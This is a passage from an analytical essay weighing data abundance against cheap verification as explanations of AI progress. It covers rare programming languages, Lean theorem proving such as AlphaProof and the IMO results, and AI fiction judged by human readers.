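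The compute needed rises quickly for longer tasks. SWE-RL trained for 1,600 steps, each with 16 attempts at 32 problems, or about 819,000 attempts, and each attempt could involve reading several whole files of code. *Dr. Zero* describes earlier self-training methods as needing a lot of compute for models that run a series of searches in each attempt. When attempts are this long and few succeed, buying a worked solution from an expert could be a cheaper way to get the next training example.

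## Programming languages with little training data

A computer can check a Fortran program as easily as a Python one, by running it, but models have far less Fortran to learn from. The Stack v2, the largest public collection of code for pretraining, has about 200 GB of Python and only about 2 GB of Fortran (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi et al., *Agnostics*, 2025). Programming languages are therefore close to a natural experiment on the two explanations. The data account predicts that models will be much worse at Fortran than at Python. The verification account is consistent with such a gap while nobody trains models on checked Fortran programs, but predicts that it will close once somebody does.

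### Common and rare languages

To compare languages fairly, researchers need the same problems in each. *MultiPL-E* (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2022) converted HumanEval and a similar Python benchmark into 18 other languages, using small programs that translated only the description, the function's first line and the tests. The model still had to write the function. A newer version of Codex solved 45.9% of the HumanEval problems in Python. It did about as well in JavaScript, TypeScript, C++ and Scala, and usually worse in rarer languages.

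There were exceptions. Lua accounted for only 0.2% of activity on GitHub, yet Codex solved more than 40% of the Lua problems. Transfer from other languages may explain this, since a loop in Lua looks much like a loop in Python. Another model, CodeGen, did well in TypeScript even though its final round of training on code didn't include it, probably because TypeScript is so similar to JavaScript. The amount of text in one language can therefore understate how much relevant text a model has learned from.

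In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026) looked for languages that barely appeared in models' training data. They chose Gleam and MoonBit, whose first stable versions came out in 2024, and translated 227 hard problems into these and seven older languages. They tested GPT-4o, o3-mini and two Qwen models, giving each model one attempt per problem.

| Languages | Public GitHub repositories per language | Problems solved |
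|---|---|---|
| Python and Java | 18.7 to 21.5 million | 59–89% |
| R, Lua, Haskell, Julia and Racket | 22,200 to 981,000 | 27–84% |
| Gleam and MoonBit | 400 to 2,900 | 0–1% |

The ranges reflect differences between models as well as between languages. Scores clearly don't fall in proportion to the amount of code. Python has 22 times as many repositories as R, but the score ranges in the first two rows overlap a lot, while scores in the third row are close to zero. A model may need a minimum exposure to a language, after which more text makes less difference. But the tests exaggerate the drop, because a single syntax error makes a whole program fail, even if the model knows most of the language.

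Gleam and MoonBit resemble mainstream languages, so they are unlikely to be simply too difficult. More training text also helped. The success rate rose to about 15% when Giagnorio and colleagues continued the pretraining of two Qwen base models on code from 2,159 Gleam and 262 MoonBit repositories. It passed 25% when they restored the models' ability to follow instructions by adding the difference in weights between Qwen's instruction-following and base versions. Neither step used a verifier.

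### Deliberately obscure languages

Some programmers invent languages as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has only eight commands, Whitespace consists of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and a Shakespeare program reads like the script of a play. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave five models 80 problems in each of five such languages. The top models solved every problem in Python, but the best result in the obscure languages was 11.2%, in Befunge-98, whose programs run in several directions across a grid. In these languages, no model solved any problem beyond the easiest quarter.

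The gap remained even though every prompt included a full description of the language. Adding three worked examples raised scores by only 0.8 points on average. Sharma and Chopra contrast this with Pyth, a compact relative of Python, in which examples had raised another group's results from 16.7% to 30.8%. Examples seem to help more when a model can relate them to a language common in its training data.

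Sharma and Chopra attribute the low scores largely to scarce training data. They counted 684,596 GitHub repositories tagged as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare. But scarcity doesn't explain the differences among the obscure languages very well. Models did best in Befunge-98, which had only 86 repositories, and solved no problems in Whitespace, which had 125. The inventors of these languages made them awkward on purpose, so the gap with Python reflects difficulty as well as unfamiliarity.

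The gap also depended on what the models could do during the test. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming*, a follow-up study, tested six coding agents (models that can edit files and run programs) on four of the five languages. According to *The Metaprogramming Reflex* (2026), a blog post about the study, GPT-5.4 solved an average of 99.7% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%. In the earlier test, GPT-5.4 solved at most 11.2% of the problems in any language.

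The strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate code in the obscure language instead of writing it directly, then ran that code to see whether it worked. They had no further training between the two tests, so the result is little evidence about learning from a verifier. It shows that a model can make up for scarce text in one language with its knowledge of another if it can check its work. This took considerable skill, however. Kimi K2.5 had the same kind of access and solved only 11.3% of the problems, although the six agents scored within 6.6 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified.

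### Programs with proofs

Running a program on a few examples can miss errors. Some languages let a programmer write a precise specification and a proof that the program meets it, and a computer then checks the proof. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on writing both the program and the proof in three such languages. The models usually had five attempts per task and saw the checker's error messages after each failure.

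| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus, for programs in Rust | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

All three checkers are exact, so verifier accuracy can't explain why the success rate in Dafny was three times that in Lean. The amount of text isn't an obvious explanation either, because people have written a great deal of mathematics in Lean. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that the models had mostly learned to prove theorems in Lean and had seen few proofs about programs. If so, data abundance should be measured by how much text the model has seen about the particular task, rather than by how much has been written in Lean overall.

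The three languages also require different amounts of work. Dafny and Verus pass much of the proof to an automatic solver, whereas in Lean the model must choose more of the steps itself. Verus is newer and has less public code than Dafny, but it also requires proofs about details such as whether a number can grow too large to store. The tasks weren't perfectly matched, either. Among the successful solutions the researchers inspected, about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had been poorly translated.

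Models have improved quickly in Dafny. On a related test of completing proofs for existing programs, the best score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% with Claude Opus 4.1 about a year later. Dafny is a niche language with an exact checker, so the verification account predicts this kind of progress. But we don't know whether Anthropic trained its models against the Dafny checker, and the models were also improving in general.

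### Training with one checker for many languages

Testing the verification account's prediction requires training a model with the checker. Reinforcement learning in a new language normally requires tests written for that language. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues avoided this by judging programs only on what they print. For example, a problem might ask for a program that reads a number and prints "True" if it isn't prime. If the input is 10, the output must be "True", whichever language the program is in. One checker can therefore serve almost any language, and adding a language takes only a few lines specifying how to install and run it.

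The researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B in each of five languages. Each copy made 32 attempts at each of 5,369 programming-contest problems, or about 172,000 attempts. The table shows scores for four of the languages on a different set of contest problems.

| Language | Share of The Stack v2 | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lua | 0.53% | 11% | 23% |
| R | 0.35% | 10% | 15% |
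| Julia | 0.10% | 10% | 22% |
| Fortran | 0.07% | 0% | 15% |

In OCaml, the fifth language, the score rose from 1% to 7%. A larger model from the same family, with 8 billion parameters, improved from 0% to 17% in Fortran.

At first, the model had very few correct Fortran programs to learn from. When the untrained model made the same number of attempts at the training problems, only 158 programs passed, a success rate of 0.09%. At that rate, a group of 32 attempts has less than a 3% chance of containing a success. The successes probably clustered on the easiest problems, so even fewer groups would have been useful.

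To help the model get started, Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues collected some of its faulty Fortran programs and asked OpenAI's o3 what misconceptions they revealed. They added o3's advice, 10 to 20 sentences long, to every training prompt but left it out of the final tests. Over the whole run, 6.64% of attempts passed, yielding about 11,400 correct programs. So a checker could amplify a very small ability, but the advice from a stronger model may have made the first successes more common. Two smaller models, with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, didn't improve with this training, perhaps because the problems were too hard for them.

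The training seems to have taught the models more about the language than about how to solve problems. In a sample of OCaml programs, the share with syntax errors fell from 55% to 35%, and the share that misused built-in functions fell from 60% to 32%. The share with logic errors rose from 18% to 25%, possibly because simpler mistakes had been hiding them. Another language model classified these errors, so the figures are approximate, but they fit the idea that Qwen had already learned from code in other languages how to solve many of the problems.

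Learning from a stronger model's programs worked less well. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate 1,987 Fortran solutions written by Claude Sonnet 4, but its score reached only 3%. Claude scored 12% on the same test, so many of its solutions were probably wrong. We can therefore infer little from this comparison about how well Qwen3-4B would have scored after training on the same number of correct, human-written Fortran programs.

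### A small model that learned FORM

The most striking example of catching up involves FORM, a language particle physicists use to manipulate algebraic expressions with millions of terms. In *LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning*, Chargeishvili (2026) found that models without documentation, including the 756-billion-parameter GLM-5.2, couldn't write a working program for any of 100 FORM tasks. Chargeishvili then used a checker to select training text and did no reinforcement learning.

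The first correct examples came from another large model, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, which wrote about 10,000 programs from plain-English instructions that specified the symbols and operations to use. FORM ran each program, and the model could use the error messages to try to repair failures. GLM-5.2 then checked whether each remaining program followed its instruction, because a program can run without errors and still compute the wrong thing. After removing duplicates, Chargeishvili had 2,465 of these training examples. Adding open-ended programs, tutorial examples, and questions and answers about FORM brought the total to 4,633.

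DeepSeek-V4 Flash was among the models that had failed without documentation, but it solved 62.3% of a separate set of fully specified tasks when given a 6,000-character extract from a guide to FORM's syntax. Its training had evidently covered enough programming and algebra for it to write FORM once it had an explanation of the syntax.

Chargeishvili then trained Qwen3-8B to imitate the examples, which took about 35 minutes on a single processor. The small model solved 97.7% of 664 fully specified tasks without documentation, while GLM-5.2 solved 75.5% with the syntax guide. On the two hardest tests, the small model scored lower than the GLM models, but both tests were too small to establish which model was better. It produced the correct output for 14.6% of tasks from a FORM tutorial, compared with 22.0% for GLM-5.2, and solved 50.0% of longer tasks, compared with 59.1% for the newer GLM-5.3.

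It isn't clear how much the checking contributed. A model trained on an earlier, unchecked set of programs wrote code that ran without error on 90.1% of the 100 tasks, compared with 84.2% for the checked set on the same version of the test. This doesn't show that checking was useless, because a program can run without error and still be incorrect, and the two sets contained different kinds of examples. The variety of the examples clearly mattered, though. When the model trained only on the 2,465 fully specified examples, 29% of its programs for these tasks ran, compared with 83% after training on the full set.

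The FORM study therefore supports the data account more directly than the verification account. A few thousand relevant examples were enough to make a small model very good at routine tasks, and people could produce them cheaply with the help of a checker and a large model. With documentation alone, 34% of the untrained Qwen3-8B's programs ran, up from 0% without it.

### Starting level and rate of improvement

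The results suggest that the amount of training text in a language affects how well a model starts out more than how quickly it improves with a checker. In the training runs by Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues, Fortran had the least text of the four languages in the table and the lowest starting score, but the largest gain. R had five times as much text as Fortran and gained a third as many points. In the chess experiments, by contrast, models that had trained on more games improved faster against the same verifier.

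Transfer from other programming languages could explain the difference. A chess model trained on few games has no related game to draw on, while a language model trained on little Fortran has still learned from a great deal of code in other languages. But four languages are too few to establish a pattern, and the training prompts contained more detailed advice for some languages than for others.

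The low scores of leading models in rare languages may also come from too little text or too little practice. Sharma and Chopra point out that laboratories have little commercial reason to train models on obscure languages, so the models have probably had little practice in them as well as little text. This may be true to a lesser degree of languages that people use at work, such as Fortran. Claude Sonnet 4, without extended reasoning, scored 6% on the Fortran test, well below the 4-billion-parameter model that had practised with a checker. A gap between Python and Fortran in a commercial model therefore isn't enough to support the data explanation.

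None of these studies has shown that practice closes the gap completely. Qwen3-4B still failed 85% of the Fortran problems after training. Its success rate rose until the training problems had nearly run out, so longer training might have raised it further. To test whether Fortran would catch up with Python, researchers would have to give copies of one model the same training in each language until both stopped improving.

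## Theorem proving in Lean

A proof passes Lean's check only if it follows from the rules of logic, whereas a test suite can miss an error in a Fortran program. Lean's main library is also much smaller than the public stock of Fortran code. Lean is therefore one of the domains that are easy to check but have little text, and for these domains the two explanations make opposite predictions.

### What Lean checks

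Here is a theorem in Lean, followed by its proof:

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P :=
  fun ⟨hp, hq⟩ => ⟨hq, hp⟩
```

The first line states that for any propositions P and Q, if "P and Q" is true, then "Q and P" is true. The second line proves this with a function that takes a proof of "P and Q", splits it into a proof of P (called hp) and a proof of Q (called hq), and returns the two in the opposite order. If the function returned ⟨hp, hq⟩ instead, Lean would reject the proof, because the first element must be a proof of Q and hp is a proof of P.

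People usually write longer proofs with tactics, which are commands that each build part of the proof, for example by simplifying an equation. A small core program called the kernel then checks the finished proof, so a faulty tactic or a model's bad guess can waste time but can't get a false theorem accepted.

Checking a finished proof takes very little time. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* times different checkers on all of Mathlib, the Lean community's shared library of mathematics. The fastest took 63 seconds, or more than 3,000 theorems a second. Several others also accepted the library. A bug in one checker could let a false proof through, but they are unlikely to all have the same bug.

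Lean checks that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. If somebody translates a problem into Lean and accidentally assumes both n > 5 and n < 3, the contradiction makes any conclusion trivial to prove. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) report that they found contradictory assumptions and false statements in miniF2F, a standard test of 488 competition problems, and had to correct it before testing their own system.

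### How much Lean people have written

The Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* list 220,675 theorems and 107,386 definitions by 588 contributors. The number of theorems has roughly tripled since the end of 2021, when the library had 72,847, according to the Lean community's *2021* review. In November 2025, the Lean community (2025) discussed a count of about 1.9 million lines in the library, including comments and blank lines.

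Mathlib is large for a proof assistant (a program for writing and checking formal proofs) but very small as training data for a language model. If its average line has 50 characters, it is about 0.1 GB, compared with 2 GB of Fortran and 200 GB of Python in The Stack v2. It might come to 30 million tokens, while DeepSeekMath collected 120 billion tokens of web pages.

Lean isn't the only proof assistant with a large library. *Size of lean/mathlib* (Huch, 2025) lists eight proof assistants with more than a million lines each, including Isabelle and Rocq. Isabelle's main archive has about 4.8 million lines by one count, more than twice as many as Mathlib. Yet the best-known AI provers of recent years nearly all use Lean. Neither verification cost nor data abundance readily explains this, since the other systems also check proofs exactly and some have more text. Developers may have chosen Lean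 because many mathematicians have adopted it. Researchers would need to train the same model with the same effort in Lean and Isabelle to find out whether Isabelle's larger archive is an advantage.

### OpenAI's early provers

OpenAI began with another proof assistant, Metamath, which builds every proof from a single rule of substitution. In *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, Polu and Sutskever (2020) trained a model called GPT-f on proofs from Metamath's library of about 38,000 theorems. The model proposed steps, Metamath checked them, and a search program followed the most promising ones. The researchers also varied the text used to train the model before it was trained on formal proofs. The table shows what share of about 1,000 unseen theorems each version proved.

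| Text before the formal proofs | 160 million parameters | 700 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0% | 31.6% |
| Web pages | 32.3% | 39.6% |
| Web pages, then code | 33.6% | 41.6% |
| Web pages, then mathematics and code | 34.8% | 42.6% |

Training on even ordinary web pages helped the larger model prove formal theorems, and mathematical text helped a little more. Without any such text, the larger model was hardly better than the smaller one. Every model also learned from the human proofs in Metamath, so the experiment shows the value of informal text but not what a prover could do without human data.

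Polu and Sutskever then took the models pretrained on mathematics and trained them further on the results of their own proof attempts. After two rounds, the smaller model had gained 5.9 points, about as much as it had gained from pretraining. The larger one had gained 4.7 points, less than half of its 11-point gain from pretraining. Adding only the successful proofs to the training data barely helped the larger model, which rose from 42.6% to 43.2%. To get most of its gain, they also had to train it to predict which intermediate goals it could prove, using examples of success and failure. They expected more rounds to bring further gains, so these figures probably understate what a verifier can add.

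Two years later, OpenAI tried a longer version of this loop in Lean. In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) gave their model many statements without proofs and repeatedly trained it on those of its own proofs that Lean accepted. They included statements of varying difficulty because a prover that fails on a hard theorem has no easier one to practise on, whereas a chess program that plays against itself always has an opponent of its own strength.

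To test whether the model could learn to prove harder problems by starting with easier ones, the researchers wrote a program that generated 5,600 inequalities at seven levels of difficulty. The model eventually proved 6 of the 800 hardest, while a version that kept searching for proofs but was not retrained proved none. On unseen theorems from Mathlib, the model's single-attempt success rate rose from 56.3% to 62.6%. By the end, the model had generated more than 90% of its training data.

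Progress on competition problems was much slower. Polu and colleagues translated 327 exercises into Lean by hand, but the model never proved more than 100 of them. With 64 attempts at each problem in the miniF2F test set, its score rose only from 33.6% to 36.6%. The researchers found that it could rarely chain more than two or three difficult steps. They also thought it had too few suitable problems to practise on, and suggested that translating ordinary mathematics by machine could supply more.

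### AlphaProof and its imported problems

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used machine translation, or autoformalization, on a very large scale. Hubert and colleagues first pretrained a network with 3 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, excluding all Lean code. They then trained it to imitate about 300,000 steps (some 5 million tokens) from human proofs in Mathlib. AlphaProof's training data before it started to practise therefore contained about 60,000 times as much general text as Lean.

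To make practice problems, the team trained a version of Google's Gemini model to translate problems into Lean, using about 2,500 translations written by experts. The team then trained the translator further on problems that already had a correct translation. A small version of AlphaProof tried to prove that each new translation was equivalent to the correct one, and the translations it proved equivalent became further training examples. The translator eventually turned about 1 million problems into 80 million Lean statements by translating each problem in many ways.

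The translations were often wrong. In a test on 50 olympiad problems, the translator got 60% right on the first try. But a wrong translation does less damage than a wrong answer key, because AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement and Lean could check either result. A mistranslated problem was therefore still a valid exercise, although possibly trivial or uninteresting. The system prioritized problems that AlphaProof solved only some of the time, and trained on successful proofs and disproofs.

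For the hardest test problems, AlphaProof also trained during the test. Gemini generated hundreds of thousands of variants of each problem, such as simpler cases and generalizations, and a copy of AlphaProof trained on these and the original. The table compares the results with those of earlier systems. Kimina-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 are Lean provers from 2025 that alternate between explanations in ordinary language and formal steps. A TPU is one of Google's AI processors.

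| Prover and computation per problem | miniF2F (school competitions) | Past IMO problems, without geometry | Putnam (university competition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polu and colleagues | 36.6% | – | – |
| Kimina-Prover | 80.7% | – | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 88.9% | – | 5.3% |
| AlphaProof, 2 TPU minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| AlphaProof, 12 TPU hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| AlphaProof, 50 TPU days on variants | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
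| AlphaProof, 500 TPU days on variants | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

AlphaProof's miniF2F scores are for the corrected version of the test, so small differences in that column mean little.

In July 2024, the team tested AlphaProof on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students. Experts translated the five problems outside geometry into Lean. Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini generated 500 candidate answers and AlphaProof eliminated many of the wrong ones. AlphaProof solved three of the five problems, including one that only five contestants had solved, and each took two to three days of training on variants of the problem. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together the two systems scored 28 out of 42 points, a silver-medal result one point short of gold.

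### What the checker and the text each contributed

AlphaProof's improvement during practice is the strongest evidence for the verification account. After its main training, it could solve about 30% of past IMO problems with only 300 steps of search. Earlier versions couldn't reach that score even with far more search, despite having the same pretraining and human proofs. A small amount of human-written Lean was enough to start this practice, which took AlphaProof far beyond what it had learned from human proofs.

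But AlphaProof's practice depended on a million problems that people had written in ordinary language, whereas AlphaZero needed only the rules of the game and a starting position. Translating the problems into Lean took about 100,000 TPU days, more than the 80,000 used for AlphaProof's main training. Learning from the human Lean proofs took only about ten TPU days. AlphaProof thus avoided the shortage of formal text partly by translating informal text.

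The results also varied by subject, even though Lean checks every subject equally well. On past IMO problems, AlphaProof eventually solved 75.7% in number theory and 72.6% in algebra, but only 20.3% in combinatorics, which deals with counting and arrangements. The translator was also weakest in combinatorics, where 33.3% of its translations were correct, compared with 76.9% in number theory and 81.3% in algebra. At the 2024 IMO, the translator correctly translated the same three problems that AlphaProof solved. Even experts failed to translate one of the two combinatorics problems on the first day.

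A shortage of well-translated practice problems could explain this pattern, which would support the data account. Or combinatorics may be hard to translate and to prove for the same reason. A problem about moves on a board may need many definitions before a proof can begin, while an equation can go into Lean almost unchanged. The translation test had only 50 problems, so the percentages for individual subjects are rough.

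Hubert and colleagues call AlphaProof's 300 billion tokens of pretraining text an essential foundation, but they don't report a version trained without it, so we don't know how well that version would have done. GPT-f, a much smaller model with only two rounds of practice, remains the more direct evidence. Informal text clearly helped GPT-f, but even the models trained without it proved about 30% of the theorems.

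### Gold medals without a proof checker

In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems from that year's IMO. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, the model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, had no internet access or tools, and worked within the contest's time limits. Three former IMO winners gave it 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI organised the test itself and has disclosed little about how it trained the model.

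Harmonic's Aristotle, which writes proofs in Lean, also reached the gold standard on the 2025 problems. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes it as combining a search for formal proofs with a system that reasons informally. So formal proving, which has the better checker, had no clear lead in 2025. It had been ahead a year earlier, when AlphaProof achieved the first medal-level result and ordinary language models were still poor at olympiad proofs. Before that, informal models had made much of their progress on problems with a single final answer, where an answer key is a good enough check.

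Lean makes proofs easier to check, but it has several disadvantages. The most obvious is that there is little Lean text to learn from, while a model that writes informal proofs can directly use methods from a huge number of textbooks and web pages. A formal proof also has to include details that people leave out. Polu and Sutskever estimate that a formal proof in Lean is one to three times as long as the informal original, and that one in Metamath is 10 to 20 times as long. Because of the extra length, a model has fewer successful attempts to learn from.

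The library can also be incomplete. Mathlib lacked so many of the concepts of olympiad geometry that Hubert and colleagues found it impractical to state many of the problems, so they used a separate system. Lean can check a proof easily only after somebody has defined the objects in it. In such areas, a shortage of human-written Lean makes checking harder, so the two explanations are not independent even in formal theorem proving.

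OpenAI's result is hard to explain by verification cost, because checking an informal proof takes an expert. In June 2025, the mathematician Terence Tao gave this as a reason why problems requiring such proofs would remain too hard for AI, saying "You can't hire enough humans to grade those". OpenAI's model solved problems of this kind a month later. If the verification account is right, something must have replaced the human graders.

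The model may have learned to reason carefully on tasks with exact checks and then applied the same habits to proofs. OpenAI says it used a general form of reinforcement learning and didn't train the model specifically for the IMO. Alternatively, a second model may have graded the proofs during training. In either case, AI can progress quickly in a domain that has no exact verifier of its own. This counts against a strict reading of Wei's law, but not against the weaker claim that the model needed reliable feedback on something.

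The model left the sixth problem unanswered instead of inventing a proof. In an interview with two of the researchers, Scientific American presents this as a step towards stopping models from making things up. If that is right, the model had some ability to judge its own proofs, which would make an outside checker less important.

Since then, provers have combined the two approaches. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes how DeepSeek-Prover-V2 uses informal reasoning to strengthen its formal proofs. Seed-Prover 1.5 learned during training when to use software tools, and it solved 11 of the 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition in Lean. Two other systems, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, solved all 12. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had solved about one in twenty of the older Putnam problems. Progress in Lean was therefore very fast, although Mathlib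 grew only modestly over the same period. Both accounts explain part of this progress, because the newer systems had exact feedback from Lean and also drew on language models that had become much better at informal mathematics.

### Lean as a check on finished proofs

At the research level, Lean has mostly been used after a model has found its proof. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal version of its Astra model had solved ten problems that had each been open for at least ten years. According to the announcement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, finding the solutions took about $2,000 worth of tokens at an earlier model's prices. People then used the model to prepare manuscripts, and after that it translated each argument into Lean. Quartz (2026) reports that the Lean files never used "sorry", the word that marks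 a missing step.

Translating a whole proof into Lean is much harder than translating a problem, because every step has to pass the check. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* mentions a mathematical physics project in which a mathematician had to guide the system for ten days. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) warns that headline results in autoformalization can overstate how reliable the whole process is, particularly on research-level theorems.

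On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by another unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. According to the Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt. Some claims concern famous open questions, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that mathematicians have not yet confirmed them.

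Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI has published Lean versions of about 42% of the main results. The day after the release, the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Lean is very good at catching sign errors in proofs, but it can't check whether a result is new or important.

These results seem to favour the data account in one respect, because the model apparently worked in ordinary mathematical language, where text is abundant, rather than in Lean, where proofs can be checked more reliably. But they don't show how the model became able to find the proofs. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether the model's training included Lean proofs. If it did, an exact verifier could have improved the model's informal reasoning too.

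Reliable translation of whole proofs would also make the two explanations harder to separate. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* describes a method by Zhou and colleagues that translates a model's informal solutions into Isabelle and keeps only those that pass the check. A laboratory could score informal proofs the same way during training, and every published theorem could then become a practice problem with an exact check. For now, manuscripts without a Lean version still need human referees, who can take months or years to check a major result.

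## Domains rich in data but hard to check

People have written enormous amounts of fiction, translation and persuasion, but no program can reliably tell whether a story is good, a translation is faithful or an argument is convincing. Theorem proving in Lean is the reverse, because data is scarce but a program can check every proof. If abundant text were enough for fast progress, models should have improved at fiction, translation and persuasion about as quickly as at programming.

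### People's votes on o1

OpenAI compared o1-preview, the first public version of o1, with GPT-4o when it released the new model in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that people saw anonymous answers from both models to difficult open-ended prompts and chose which they preferred. They preferred o1-preview by a large margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not on some natural-language tasks. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, adds that they preferred GPT-4o for "personal writing".

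People judged every category, so the gap between code and writing can't come from scoring code with an exact test and writing with a noisy one. The result fits the verification account, because reinforcement learning helped most where answers are easy to check. But the comparison covers only two models, and o1-preview was an early release that may have had less training in style than GPT-4o.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Karpathy about this unevenness in an October 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Patel found it surprising that a supposedly general technology earned most of its API revenue (what developers pay to build on the models) from coding. Karpathy answered that programming has always worked through text, that there is a lot of it to learn from, and that programmers have already built tools an AI can use. For instance, a standard tool shows which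 lines of a program have changed, but nothing similar exists for slides.

Patel objected that models also disappointed him on text-only tasks, such as rewriting transcripts. He said his friend Andy Matuschak had failed to get good flashcards from a model despite trying worked examples, fine-tuning and much else. Karpathy replied that code is more structured than other text, then admitted he might not have a very good answer. These are two people's impressions, but Patel's objection is a problem for any explanation based only on the amount of text. Karpathy did not mention automatic checks in his answer, though he made them central to his explanation a month later in *Verifiability*.

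### Fiction after training on one author's books

More text of the right kind can greatly improve AI fiction without any verifier. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes to imitate award-winning authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. AI models wrote excerpts from the same instructions, which included 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and an outline of the content. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared the excerpts without knowing who had written them.

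In the first condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had only the instructions. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into passages, had GPT-4o describe what happens in each, and trained the model to turn the description back into the passage. They left out the passages they had based the test on.

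The study reports odds ratios, which can make a preference look stronger than it was. If readers choose the AI's excerpt with probability p, the ratio is (p / (1 − p))², so a ratio of 8.16 means they chose it about 74% of the time. The table converts each ratio into the approximate share of judgements that favoured the AI.

| Readers and question | Instructions only | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
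| Writers: which is better written? | 27% | 58% |
| Writers: which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
| General readers: which is better written? | 57% | 70% |
| General readers: which is closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |

The columns aren't perfectly comparable, because the first covers three models and 50 authors and the second covers GPT-4o and 30 authors. Still, a rise from 27% to 58% among expert readers is large for training that only imitated existing text. The training was also cheap, at a median cost of $81 per author, which implies about three million tokens at $25 per million. Results weren't better for authors with more text, so the amount hardly mattered within this range.

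The reason the training worked is less clear. Developers had probably already trained GPT-4o on many books, perhaps including some by these authors. Fine-tuning may have added knowledge of each author's style, or it may have removed bad habits from the model's writing. A program for detecting AI text identified 97% of the excerpts written from instructions alone as AI-written, but only 3% of those written after fine-tuning. Experts had disliked the excerpts written from instructions alone partly because of their clichés.

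Some of those habits may come from the later stages of training. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) compared very short stories from successive training stages of the same models. It found that post-training made a model's writing more predictable but barely changed its taste when judging stories by others. If the same is true of GPT-4o, an inexact reward had suppressed an ability the model had already learned from text, and fine-tuning on the books helped restore it. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning another copy on ordinary web prose. If that copy also lost its clichés and won over expert readers, the books would explain less of the improvement.

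By 2026, judgments of AI fiction varied a lot with who was judging and how the model had been trained. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), blind raters scored stories on 11 aspects of creativity and found significant differences on only two, authenticity and elaboration, both favouring the AI. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a New York Times quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI passages. But *Fabula* (2026), which describes a storytelling tool developed with writers, cites complaints about clichés, missing subtext and predictable endings in stories from models without special training, though it adds that newer models seem to be improving.

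### What human judgement costs

The fiction study also suggests why nobody trains a model on millions of expert opinions about prose. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid their expert readers $75 for ten comparisons of quality, or $7.50 each. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million checked attempts, and paying for one expert comparison per attempt at that rate would cost about $40 million.

A large laboratory could afford that, but the delay would be harder to accept. R1-Zero's training had 10,400 steps, and each step could begin only after the previous step's attempts had been scored. If readers took one hour per step, training would last more than 14 months, even with readers working around the clock.

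People also disagree about prose. Kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 when readers agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. On which excerpt was better written, the expert readers had a kappa of 0.41 before fine-tuning and 0.67 after it, while the general readers had 0.08 and 0.12. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports that lay readers mostly mentioned flow and clarity, while experts analysed narrative voice, imagery and the inner lives of characters. A reward based on lay opinion would therefore train a model towards different prose than a reward based on expert opinion.

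Language models are much cheaper judges, but *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* found that they strongly favoured AI stories over human ones. On some aspects, the judge gave all AI stories the same score, even when different models had written them. Identical scores are useless for reinforcement learning, which needs differences between attempts. The bias also casts some doubt on the large gains in conversation reported in *Where and What to Reward?*, which relied on model judges.

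### Translation

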